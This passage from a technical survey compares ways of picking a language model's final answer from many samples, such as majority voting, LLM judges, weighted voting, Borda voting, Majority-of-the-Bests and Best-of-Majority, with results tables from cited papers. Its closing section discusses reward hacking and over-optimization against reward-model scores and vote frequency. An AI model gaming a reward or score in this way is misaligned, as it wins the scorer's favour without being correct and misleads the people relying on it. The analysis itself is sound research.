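| GSM8K | 1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) | 30 | 2 | 14 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) | 17 | 3 | 11 |
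| GSM8K | 7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| MATH-500 | 1.5B | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) | 55 | 2 | 19 |
| MATH-500 | 3B | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) | 48 | 1 | 27 |
| MATH-500 | 7B | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) | 24 | 2 | 4 |

Counting did better than judging in all six comparisons, but at 7B the difference could be due to chance. Counting's lead shrank steadily with model size on GSM8K, while on MATH-500 it was largest at 3B. The 7B judge came closer to counting mainly because it overrode the majority less often. In the 11 cases where only one of the judge's and the majority's answers was right, the 7B judge was right in 3.

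The 1.5B judge picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time, which suggests that it was often responding to position rather than quality. The judges also seem to have written very little. On GSM8K, eight samples from the 1.5B model averaged about 2,376 tokens in total, and the whole procedure, including the verdict, averaged 2,369. The experiment therefore mainly tests verdicts that small models give without a long critique.

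The result at 7B is also sensitive to unfinished answers. Mirzaei stopped every response at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. On the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method gave a readable answer, the 7B judge beat a vote using the same amount of compute by 2.7 points. Those questions were probably easier than the rest, so neither figure is enough to tell which method is better at that size.

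Asking a model to revise its answer worked worse than asking it to choose among several. At the 7B scale, two procedures in which the model criticized its answer and tried again scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

### The compute at which verification overtakes voting

Singhi and colleagues let the judge reason much more. They gave GPT-4o the reference solutions and had it write critiques of a smaller model's solutions. They kept the critiques that reached the right verdict and fine-tuned the smaller model on them so that it could judge its own solutions. The model scored each solution by averaging the probability of "Yes" after each of up to 32 critiques. They also tested two larger models with a prompt alone, without fine-tuning.

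The table shows how much more computation pointwise verification needed than voting, first to match it and then to achieve the stated gain.

| Model | Judge | Benchmark | To match voting | To beat voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
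| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | GPQA-Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Voting did better at small compute budgets because additional samples were still improving it. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting levelled off at around 128 solutions, and critiques became the better use of extra computation only after that.

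Some of the gains are too small to measure well. The experiments used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, so Llama-3.3-70B's two gains are each about two questions. The compute estimates are also approximate, because Singhi and colleagues set λ from the maximum output lengths they allowed rather than the actual lengths.

The crossover came earlier with a better judge. On MATH, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge reached the same accuracy as the prompted version of the model with as little as one sixteenth of the computation. Verification also helped more on hard problems, where it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

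A developer with more computation also has to divide it between solutions and critiques. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, it was therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

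### Ten thousand critiques per question

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used pointwise verification on a much larger scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 responses to a question, then checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the response as a theorem with lemmas and proofs and looked for errors. If the three best responses scored within five percentage points of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared each pair 100 times.

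| Benchmark | Questions | One response | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | Verification of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 responses gave the wrong answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so a vote could not have selected 601. The checks gave the correct response a score of 98%, while no response that answered 1 scored above 36%.

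The pairwise comparisons mattered most on MATH, where the top three responses had an average score of nearly 90%. Verification solved 457 problems without the comparisons, three fewer than voting, and 467 with them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that differences between two responses help the judge find mistakes it might miss when reading one response alone.

Different budgets largely explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Singhi and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 10,000 checks on an AIME question take about 130 million tokens and cost $650. The same number of tokens would produce nearly 16,000 more responses, even if each ran to the maximum length of 8,192 tokens. But on AIME, a vote over 10,000 responses was no more accurate than a vote over 50, so voting had stopped improving at this scale. Singhi and colleagues also found that verification outperforms voting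 at very large budgets.

Cheaper versions kept part of the gain. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks reduced the cost to about $200 per question, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge reduced it to $12. With Flash judging the larger model's responses, the system solved 7 AIME problems and 84 LiveBench Reasoning problems, still well ahead of voting. It solved only one more problem than voting on LiveBench Math and four fewer on MATH.

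Zhao and colleagues also found that larger pools made the judge more successful on questions with at least one correct response. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to verify. This trend is the opposite of over-optimization, but they measured it only up to 200 responses and excluded questions that voting already answered correctly. Each result in the table comes from one run, so the AIME lead of four problems is particularly uncertain.

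### One list instead of many critiques

Listwise judging can overtake voting at a much smaller compute budget because one call covers many solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues compared a vote over 2N solutions with N solutions followed by N listwise judgments, treating the two as roughly equal in compute.

| Model | N | Vote over 2N | N solutions and N judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 | 82.8% | 82.4% |
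| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8 | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16 | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 16 | 68.0% | 71.9% |

The judge did better than majority voting in five of the six comparisons. With 16 solutions, the whole procedure took 32 long generations, whereas critiquing each solution 32 times would have taken 512 more. Majority voting had also nearly levelled off. With QwQ-32B, going from 8 solutions to 32 added only 1.6 points.

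The comparison slightly favors the judge because the count of generations leaves out both the step in which another model shortened each solution to a summary and the compute used to read the summaries. The 2.7-point lead for DeepSeek-R1-0528 at N = 16 is about seven problems out of 256, and Toshniwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Even so, their reasoning models were much better at judging their own solutions than the small Qwen2.5 models that gave quick verdicts.

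### Programs, fresh samples and a second model

Ma and Zhang measured how often a judge has a correct answer to choose, using three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct 87.7% of the time (coverage). When the vote was wrong, the responses included a correct answer in 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect judge would have left more than half of the errors in place.

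Ma and Zhang then tested methods that can produce new answers. Each method made eight further attempts at the problem and overrode the vote only if at least k of them agreed on a different answer. The attempts were samples from the same model, programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, or samples from a different model, called the helper. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each helper column is an average over three pairs of models.

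| Agreement required | Fresh samples | Executed programs | More accurate helper | Less accurate helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.74 | +2.15 | +8.59 | −1.19 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.15 | +2.59 | +5.03 | −0.67 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.00 | +2.52 | +3.19 | +0.22 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.00 | +1.70 | +0.30 | +0.52 |

Fresh samples made little difference because they came from the same distribution as the original 16. With a threshold of five, they confirmed the vote in 76.5% of cases. When the vote was wrong, they usually split among several answers instead of agreeing on the right one.

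Executed programs produced more rescues than regressions at every threshold. Raising the threshold from five to six reduced regressions from 0.67 to zero per 100 cases and rescues only from 2.81 to 2.59. Ma and Zhang had earlier tested whether running the programs mattered, using gpt-oss-20b. Execution raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict the output of the same programs produced no overrides. Execution evidently supplied results that the model couldn't reliably work out itself. But the 15 overrides in that test came from only five questions.

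A more accurate helper gave the largest gains, but using the helper alone worked just as well. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.6% with a 16-response vote, and overrides from Qwen3-30B raised this to 83.6%. Eight responses from Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.0%, so the combined system used 16 extra responses without any benefit. With a less accurate helper, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

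Requiring more agreement reduced regressions partly by preventing overrides. When Ma and Zhang required all eight programs to agree, the programs changed the answer on only eight distinct questions, too few to show that unanimous overrides are safe.

They also tested ordinary judges under an earlier protocol, which applied only to pools with weak agreement. When a model judged its own five leading answers under a strict rule for accepting overrides, the gain was 0.1 points. When the much larger gpt-oss-120b chose among the smaller DeepSeek model's five leading answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 points on the development questions.

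### How accurate the judge must be on close votes

Shu's experiment, in which a verifier's verdict replaces one of seven votes, leads to an exact condition for success. Call a vote close if three or four of the seven answers are correct. Let q be the share of close votes in which four are correct, so the majority is already right, and let a be the verifier's accuracy on the same questions.

If three votes are correct, the program removes a wrong vote with probability 4/7, and a correct verdict then rescues the question. If four are correct, it removes a right vote with probability 4/7, and a wrong verdict then causes a regression. Shu derives the net change from the verifier's accuracy in each case, and the formula simplifies to

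change in accuracy on close votes = (4/7)(a − q).

A verifier helps only if it is right more often than the majority on the questions where its verdict can change the answer. On those questions, 70% accuracy isn't enough if the majority is right 75% of the time, but accuracy below 50% can be enough if the majority is usually wrong.

| Generator | Verifier | Verifier's accuracy, all questions | Verifier's accuracy, close votes | Majority's accuracy, close votes | Change in points |
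|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 86.4% | 44.1% | +24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 63.2% | 54.9% | 74.5% | −11.2 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.0% | 35.7% | 78.6% | −24.5 |

In the last row, which is based on only 14 close votes, the verifier was about as accurate as the generator overall but still made the results worse. When Shu counted votes for actual answers instead, the strong mathematics verifier still gained 15.0 points on questions where one vote could change the result.

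### When a judge repays its cost

The better voting works, the harder it is for a judge to rescue more questions than it spoils. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, a judge choosing from the pool could rescue at most 9.3 questions out of 100 but could spoil 78.4. If it rescued half of the 9.3, it would gain 4.65 points, but overriding 6% of the correct votes would erase that gain. Mirzaei's small judges lost more than they gained because they overrode many correct majorities and rescued very few wrong ones.

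Even a judge that corrects more answers than it spoils is worth using only if its tokens wouldn't help more elsewhere. While voting is still improving, those tokens are usually better used on more samples. Once voting levels off, a modest improvement from judging can be worthwhile if the developer accepts the extra compute. The budget at which judging becomes worthwhile depends on the judge's format as well as the model. Toshniwal and colleagues' listwise judge was ahead of voting with 8 to 32 generations in total, while Singhi and colleagues' pointwise judges often needed thousands.

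The judge also needs information that the vote lacks. Long comparisons of solutions, training on verified critiques and the results of executed programs all provided some, but a few more samples from the same model did not. A stronger model can also provide it, but the developer should first check whether that model would do better answering the questions itself.

These conclusions apply to questions with answers that a program can count. Mirzaei points out that for an essay or a plan, the practical alternative to a judge may be to return one response at random, and that even a judge that is less accurate than voting on mathematics might do better than random choice.

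## Rules that combine votes and scores

Several rules combine the vote counts used in majority voting with the reward-model scores used in reranking, instead of relying on only one of them. They need the same samples and reward-model calls as reranking, and the remaining arithmetic takes almost no computation.

### Weighted voting and its limit

Weighted voting returns the answer with the largest sum of scores. If pₐ is again the probability that a response gives answer a, and μₐ is the average score of those responses, the sum for a in a pool of N responses is about Npₐμₐ. Since N is the same for every answer, the rule converges to the answer with the largest pₐμₐ. *Inference Scaling Laws* proves that expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast, as it does with a plain vote.

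In the limit, the correct answer therefore beats a more frequent rival only if its higher average score makes up for its lower frequency. In the earlier case, 60% of samples give the wrong answer X and 25% are correct, so the correct answer wins only if its average score is more than 2.4 times that of X. If no score can exceed 1 and X averages more than 0.42, weighted voting will return X even if the reward model ranks every correct response above every response that gives X.

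*Inference Scaling Laws* also contains an informal claim that weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting whenever the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. With two possible answers and positive scores, the limit is indeed at least as high. With more answers, it can be lower:

| Answer | Probability | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
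| One wrong answer | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| All other wrong answers | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Wrong responses in this example have an average score of 0.51, so the reward model still scores correct ones higher on average. Even so, weighted voting converges to the wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly, while plain voting converges to the correct one. In the experiments with a 34-billion-parameter process reward model on GSM8K and MATH problems, however, weighted voting consistently beat plain voting.

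### Score scales and Borda voting

Reranking depends only on the order of the scores, but weighted voting depends on the numbers themselves. In the ten-response example from the start, where the correct answer is 12, each of these changes keeps the responses in the same order:

| Change to every score | Weighted voting returns |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Add 0.4 | 15 |
| Take the square root | 15 |
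| Subtract 0.6 | 7 |
| Raise to the fourth power | 7 |

Adding a constant to the scores or taking their root brings the ratios between them closer to 1, which moves the rule towards a plain vote. Subtracting a constant or raising the scores to a power widens those ratios and moves the rule towards reranking.

Negative scores are a worse problem because each extra response with a negative score lowers its answer's total. This may explain why weighted voting did much better with ArmoRM than with GRM in experiments by Rakhsha and colleagues. It beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of generator and benchmark with ArmoRM, but in only 7 with GRM. On CommonsenseQA with Llama, weighted voting with GRM scored 36.35%, less than half the accuracy of plain voting. Reranking with the same GRM scores beat both voting methods, so GRM ranked the responses usefully even though adding up its scores didn't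 help.

Borda voting avoids the problem by replacing scores with ranks. The lowest-scored response in a pool of N gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on up to N − 1 for the highest. The program adds up the points for each answer and returns the answer with the most. In the example, the answer 12 gets 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 points, the answer 15 gets 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 points, the answer 7 gets 9 points, and the answer 9 gets 0 points.

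Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores, so a response gains as much from barely beating the next one as from beating it by a wide margin. An answer's frequency also still matters a lot. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the reward model ranks every correct response above every wrong one. As the number of samples grows, Borda voting returns the correct answer only if the probability of sampling it is above 1 − √½, or about 29%. A plain vote needs a probability above 50%, while reranking succeeds at any probability above zero.

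### The best weight for each response

In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a weight by finding the answer that makes the observed pool most probable. Suppose there are K candidate answers and each response is correct with probability q. Let f₁(s) be the probability density of score s among correct responses, and f₀(s) its density among wrong ones.

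If a is the true answer, the responses contribute these factors to the probability of the pool:

- A response that gives a contributes q × f₁(s).
- A response that gives any other answer contributes (1 − q)/(K − 1) × f₀(s).

Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. Next, subtract the sum that would result if every response were wrong, which is the same for every candidate a. The responses that give other answers cancel out, and each response that gives a keeps the weight

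w(s) = log(f₁(s)/f₀(s)) + log(q(K − 1)/(1 − q)).

The rule returns the answer with the largest total weight. The first term measures how much more typical the score is of a correct response than of a wrong one. The second measures the generator's reliability and is positive when q is above 1/K. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero, and the best rule when q is above 1/K is a plain majority vote.

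The derivation assumes that:

- every candidate answer is equally likely before sampling;
- the responses are independent of one another, given the true answer;
- a response's score depends only on whether that response is correct;
- wrong responses spread evenly over the wrong answers.

The last assumption fails on questions where most samples share one mistake, so the formula gives their agreement too much weight.

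Weights can be negative. With four candidate answers and q = 0.3, the reliability term is log(0.9/0.7), or 0.25. A score that is twice as common among correct responses as among wrong ones gives a weight of 0.69 + 0.25 = 0.94. A score that is half as common gives −0.69 + 0.25 = −0.44, so the response lowers its own answer's total. If that answer were right, the response would be correct but have an unusually low score, and many correct responses are unlikely to all score that low.

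In ordinary weighted voting with scores between 0 and 1, a poor response cannot count against its answer, because even a very low score adds something to the total. Suppose the example had ten responses with the answer 15 instead of five, with each old score appearing twice. The total for 15 would rise from 1.5 to 3.0 and beat the 2.1 for 12. If the program first subtracted 0.5 from every score, the total for 15 would fall from −1.0 to −2.0, and 12 would still win with 0.6.

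### Learning the weights

A developer doesn't know f₁, f₀ or q, and Kuang and colleagues found that the best weights differed greatly between pairs of generator and reward model. They therefore fitted the weights for each pair on a set of questions with known answers. They tried three forms:

- Linear weights are s − b, where b is the score at which the weight changes sign.
- Logit weights are logit(s) − logit(b), where logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)). This stretches the differences between scores near 0 or 1.
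- Density weights use the full formula, with smoothed estimates of f₁ and f₀ and an estimate of q from the scores on each question.

For the linear and logit weights, b was set to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the labelled questions. The search allowed negative values, but the best b for linear weights was above zero for every generator, which supports giving negative weight to low scores.

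They tested the 35 pairings of five generators and seven process reward models, with up to 32 responses per question on MATH and 112 on MATH500. On average, logit weights surpassed the full-budget accuracy of ordinary weighted voting with 37.1% of the computation on MATH (about 12 samples instead of 32) and 21.3% on MATH500 (about 24 instead of 112). The savings are this large partly because the accuracy of weighted voting was barely rising with more samples, so it would need many more to match even a small gain.

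The table below gives accuracy on MATH with 32 responses, averaged over the five generators, for five of the reward models. For the last column, Kuang and colleagues set the weights for each question using its correct answer, so that column shows an upper limit on accuracy and the method can't be used in practice.

| Reward model | Voting | Reranking | Weighted voting | Logit weights | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
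| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 68.4% |

Voting ignores the reward model, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. The higher figure in the Skywork row suggests that some of its responses or questions were different, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

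Most of the improvement over weighted voting comes from two of the five generators, both DeepSeek models. Excluding the first reward model, which hardly helped anywhere, logit weights changed the score by +3.5 to +6.1 points with the DeepSeek generators and by −0.1 to +1.7 points with the other three. On MATH500, with only 300 test questions, the average change across the same five reward models ranged from −0.1 to +2.4 points.

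The density weights follow the theory most closely but did worse than the two simpler forms. The estimate of q was off by more than 0.2 on average with most reward models, and the score distributions varied widely from question to question. When Kuang and colleagues replaced the reward model with artificial scores drawn from the same two distributions on every question, the density weights did best, averaging 57.1% against 55.8% for logit weights. So the formula seems sound, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Kuang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the right weights for each question, but it didn't generalize.

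The fitted weights transferred to some extent between subjects. For Llama-3.1-8B on 11 MMLU-Pro subjects, Kuang and colleagues fitted logit weights on one subject and tested them on the others. Accuracy averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary weighted voting and 54.4% for a plain vote. Most of the gain over a plain vote therefore came from using scores at all, and fitting the weights added only 0.6 points.

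### Majority-of-the-Bests

Reranking's choice can vary from one pool to the next. Majority-of-the-Bests, the rule that Rakhsha and colleagues propose, estimates which answer reranking would return most often and returns that answer every time. It reuses a single pool of N scored responses:

1. Draw m responses from the pool at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring response among them.
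3. Repeat these two steps many times, for example 10,000.
4. Return the answer that won most often.

Drawing repeatedly from the same pool in this way is called bootstrapping. The program could instead split the pool into separate groups of m and rerank each group once, but 128 responses would make only 11 groups of 11. Rakhsha and colleagues found that bootstrapping gave a better estimate of how often each answer wins.

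The subsets must be much smaller than the pool. If m equals N, the top-scoring response appears in about 63% of the subsets and wins each of those, so the procedure returns the same answer as ordinary reranking. If m is 1, it is a plain vote. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the scores, the estimate converges to the true frequencies if m grows with N while m/N shrinks to zero. Setting m to √N, rounded down, meets the condition on m. They also tried choosing m adaptively, by comparing several sizes and picking the one where the frequencies change least from one size to the next. Both choices came close to the best m in hindsight.

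An exact formula for how often each response wins makes the simulation unnecessary. If no scores tie, the response ranked j-th from the top wins a subset with probability

((N − j + 1)/N)^m − ((N − j)/N)^m.

The first term is the chance that no higher-ranked response is in the subset, and the second is the chance that the response itself is also missing. Majority-of-the-Bests is therefore a weighted vote whose weights depend only on rank. At m = 2, the weights fall by equal steps, as in Borda voting with half a point added to each response's score. Larger m gives more weight to the top ranks.

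In the ten-response example, √10 rounds down to 3. The single 7 ranks first, the three 12s rank second to fourth, and the five 15s rank fifth to ninth.

| Subset size m | 12 (correct) | 15 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.513 | 0.215 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0.047 | 0.469 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.006 | 0.651 | 0.000 |

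The rule returns 12 for any m from 2 to 6. At m = 3, reranking a single random subset would be correct only 51% of the time, but 12 is still clearly the most frequent winner.

The same step can lower accuracy when a wrong answer wins most often. In the earlier model with two possible answers and a slope of 7.4, Majority-of-the-Bests approaches 100% accuracy on questions the generator gets right 20% of the time, while reranking approaches 65%. On questions the generator gets right 10% of the time, Majority-of-the-Bests approaches zero, while reranking approaches 45%.

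Rakhsha and colleagues compared the rules on pools of 128 responses. These are averages over three generators and five benchmarks, using the adaptive m:

| Reward model | Voting | Reranking | Weighted voting | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 65.7% | 66.8% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| GRM | 65.7% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 65.7% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 70.8% |

With ArmoRM and GRM, Majority-of-the-Bests beat plain voting in all 30 setups. Rakhsha and colleagues report that it also beat reranking in 25 of them, although their tables show 23 gains, two ties and five small losses. Because it uses only the ranks of the scores, it was not harmed by the GRM scores that ruined weighted voting on CommonsenseQA. With the newer Skywork model, weighted voting came within half a point of Majority-of-the-Bests on average and beat it in 5 of 15 setups. Much of the rule's advantage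 over weighted voting may therefore come from ignoring the scale of the scores.

Majority-of-the-Bests only delays the over-optimization caused by rare errors. In a version of the earlier case, 1% of responses give the same wrong answer and always get the highest scores. With 128 samples, reranking is right 28% of the time. Majority-of-the-Bests uses subsets of 11, and a wrong response has the top score in only about 10% of them, so it nearly always returns the correct answer. With 10,000 samples, the subsets grow to 100, a wrong response has the top score in about 63% of them, and Majority-of-the-Bests returns the wrong answer.

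### Best-of-Majority

Best-of-Majority also handles rare errors, by dropping every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold α and returning the highest-scoring answer that remains. With α at 5%, it would drop the rare errors in the previous example no matter how many samples the developer drew.

In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyse the rule's regret, the average amount by which the true reward of the returned response falls short of the best possible. They let the system submit k responses and count only the best one, but the results below are for k = 1. The coverage coefficient C, from Huang and colleagues' analysis, here equals 1/p, where p is the probability of the single best answer.

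They first prove that neither plain rule is safe at every N:

- For majority voting, there are questions on which regret stays above a fixed constant however large N becomes. This is also true of weighted voting, even if every score is exactly right.
- For reranking, there are questions on which regret stays above a constant while N is at most C, because the pool often lacks the best answer. With larger N, the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(Nε²), up to a constant, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error.

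The result for weighted voting depends on answers that deserve partial credit. Suppose the best answer has probability 0.2 and true reward 1, while a mediocre answer has probability 0.8 and true reward 0.5. With exact scores, the totals per sample approach 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the mediocre answer wins. If every wrong answer scored 0, as in a perfectly graded mathematics problem, ordinary weighted voting would succeed as soon as one correct response appeared.

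For Best-of-Majority, Di and colleagues set α = 3/(4C) and draw at least 16C log(C/ε²) samples. The regret is then at most

ε_opt + a constant × √(Cε²),

where ε_opt is the error in the score of the best answer. N doesn't appear in this bound, so drawing more samples than necessary can't weaken the guarantee. They also prove that no selection rule can have a better worst-case bound, apart from constant factors.

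The filter works because ε² is an average over ordinary responses. A response with probability 0.0001 could have a huge error without changing that average much, but a common answer could not. With enough samples, every answer that passes the filter very probably has a true probability of at least 1/(4C). Its squared error times that probability can't exceed ε², so its error is at most √(4Cε²). The best answer very probably passes too, since its probability is 1/C and the threshold is three quarters of that.

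If the best answer has probability 0.2 and ε² is 0.01, the theorem gives α = 15% and about 500 samples. In practice, a developer can't set α this way, because the probability of the best answer is unknown and varies between questions. If α is too high, the filter removes the correct answer, and if it is too low, rare errors survive. In the ten-response example, the rule returns 12 when α is above 10% and at most 30%. A lower α lets 7 through, and an α between 30% and 50% leaves only 15.

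Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority with the AceMath-7B reward model. On AIME 2024 problems answered by Qwen3-4B, they increased the number of samples, N, from 100 to 2,000. Voting's accuracy stayed low and reranking's tended to fall, while Best-of-Majority was more accurate than both from N = 200 onwards and did not decline significantly. It also beat both rules on MATH-500 with the same generator. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it only matched reranking on GSM8K.

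In the AIME run, an answer had to exceed a threshold of only 1.5% of the responses at N = 100 and 0.5% at larger N, so 11 responses out of 2,000 were enough. The improvement over reranking therefore came from removing only the rarest answers. The reranking baseline was unusual because Di and colleagues scored each answer by the average score of its responses. Ordinary reranking uses the highest single score, which gives a frequent answer more chances to win, so its accuracy might have declined less. The main comparison doesn't include weighted voting.

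### When combining adds little

All the rules share a weakness, which appears when they are applied to the ten-response example, first with the original scores and then with every response of 15 scored 0.9. The correct answer is 12 in both cases.

| Rule | Original scores | Every 15 scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 15 | 15 |
| Reranking | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted voting | **12** | 15 |
| Borda voting | **12** | 15 |
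| Linear weights, b = 0.5 | **12** | 15 |
| Majority-of-the-Bests, m = 3 | **12** | 15 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 20% | **12** | 15 |

With the original scores, voting and reranking make different mistakes, and each combined rule uses one kind of evidence to correct the other. After the change, the most common answer is wrong and the reward model also scores it higher than the correct one, so every combined rule returns the wrong answer.

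Combining votes and scores also gains little over a plain vote when the reward model is weak. In Kuang and colleagues' MATH experiment, reranking with Qwen-PRM800K-7B scored well below a plain vote, and combining the two beat the vote by only half a point. The results were similar in a test on MATH500 that used the generator's confidence in its own answers as the score. Reranking reached 36.7%, plain and weighted voting both reached 61.3%, and logit weights reached 62.0%.

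Adding a vote helps little when reranking is already strong. With Skywork-PRM-1.5B, weighted voting with logit weights beat reranking by 0.6 points, while ordinary weighted voting did worse than reranking. On CommonsenseQA, reranking beat voting in all six of Rakhsha and colleagues' setups with ArmoRM and GRM, and Majority-of-the-Bests had the same average accuracy as reranking.

Finally, the scores may already have influenced which solutions were generated. *Inference Scaling Laws* introduces a tree search called REBASE, which scores partial solutions with a process reward model and generates more continuations of the promising ones. With Mistral-7B on MATH500, a weighted vote over 32 REBASE solutions scored 45.0%, compared with 42.8% for a weighted vote over 256 ordinary samples. But weighted voting improved on plain voting much less with REBASE solutions than with ordinary samples. The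 search had probably discarded most low-scoring solutions before the vote, leaving scores too similar to change many results.

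## Whether a vote can be gamed

Majority voting uses no reward model, so a response can't win by exploiting a learned score. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that voting "mitigates reward hacking", and *TTVS* (2026) calls a reward based on the vote "robust". The claim is right about errors in a scorer, but it leaves out the ways agreement among samples can be misleading.

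### The case for robustness

A long, confident solution that a reward model would overrate counts for no more in a vote than any other.

This protects voting from rare errors. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.01 and the correct one 0.50. By the square-root bound, the chance that the wrong answer ties or wins is at most 2.5% with 10 samples and less than one in a quadrillion with 100. In the earlier example, where such an error always got the top score, reranking returned it 63% of the time with 100 samples.

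Voting is also hard to disrupt from outside. An attacker who adds one response to the pool can change the result only if the leading answer is at most one vote ahead. Under reranking, an added response wins if it gets the highest score, however many others are in the pool.

### Frequency is also a proxy

The objection is that frequency is only a proxy for correctness. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about rewards based on agreement. Voting can be written as reranking in which each response's score is the number of responses in the pool with the same answer. This score is not learned, but it still measures agreement rather than correctness.

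In the earlier example, 60% of samples give the wrong answer X, 25% are correct and the rest are scattered. The proxy here is the probability the model gives to an answer. It averages about 0.42 (0.60² + 0.25²) for a single random sample and is 0.60 for the answer that wins a large vote. Voting therefore raises the proxy while accuracy falls from 25% to zero. This is over-optimization in the same sense as with a reward model, and it happens on every question whose most common answer is wrong. Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning makes the remaining wrong answers more alike.

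### How far each rule can move the output

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier for reranking, also gives a limit for voting, which follows from the definitions rather than from experiments.

Let p be the probability of the mode. In the limit of many samples, the divergence of the vote's result from the model's original answer distribution is

1 × log(1/p) = −log p.

For a mode with probability p = 0.40, the limit is 0.92 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Once the vote is nearly certain to return the mode, more samples have almost no further effect. The same limit applies to whole responses if the system returns a random one of the responses that gave the winning answer. Each response ending in the mode becomes 1/p, or 2.5, times as likely, and the probability of every other response falls to zero.

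The bound for reranking keeps growing with N and reaches 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The table shows how soon it passes the limit for voting.

| Probability of the mode | Limit for voting, in nats | N at which the reranking bound passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 27 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 135 |

Voting can change the distribution of outputs more than reranking does. If the most common answer has a probability of only 0.02, a large vote moves the output further from the model's original distribution than reranking 100 samples can.

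Voting shifts the distribution of responses by a bounded amount, which limits how much more common a rare fault can become. If 1% of a model's responses share a fault and the most common answer has probability 0.40, at most 2.5% (1% / 0.40) of the responses returned by a large vote can have that fault. Reranking N samples can make the fault up to N times as common.

But the formula doesn't depend on whether the mode is correct. In the example with answer X, the vote moves the output by only 0.51 nats, less than when the mode is correct and has probability 0.40, yet accuracy falls to zero.

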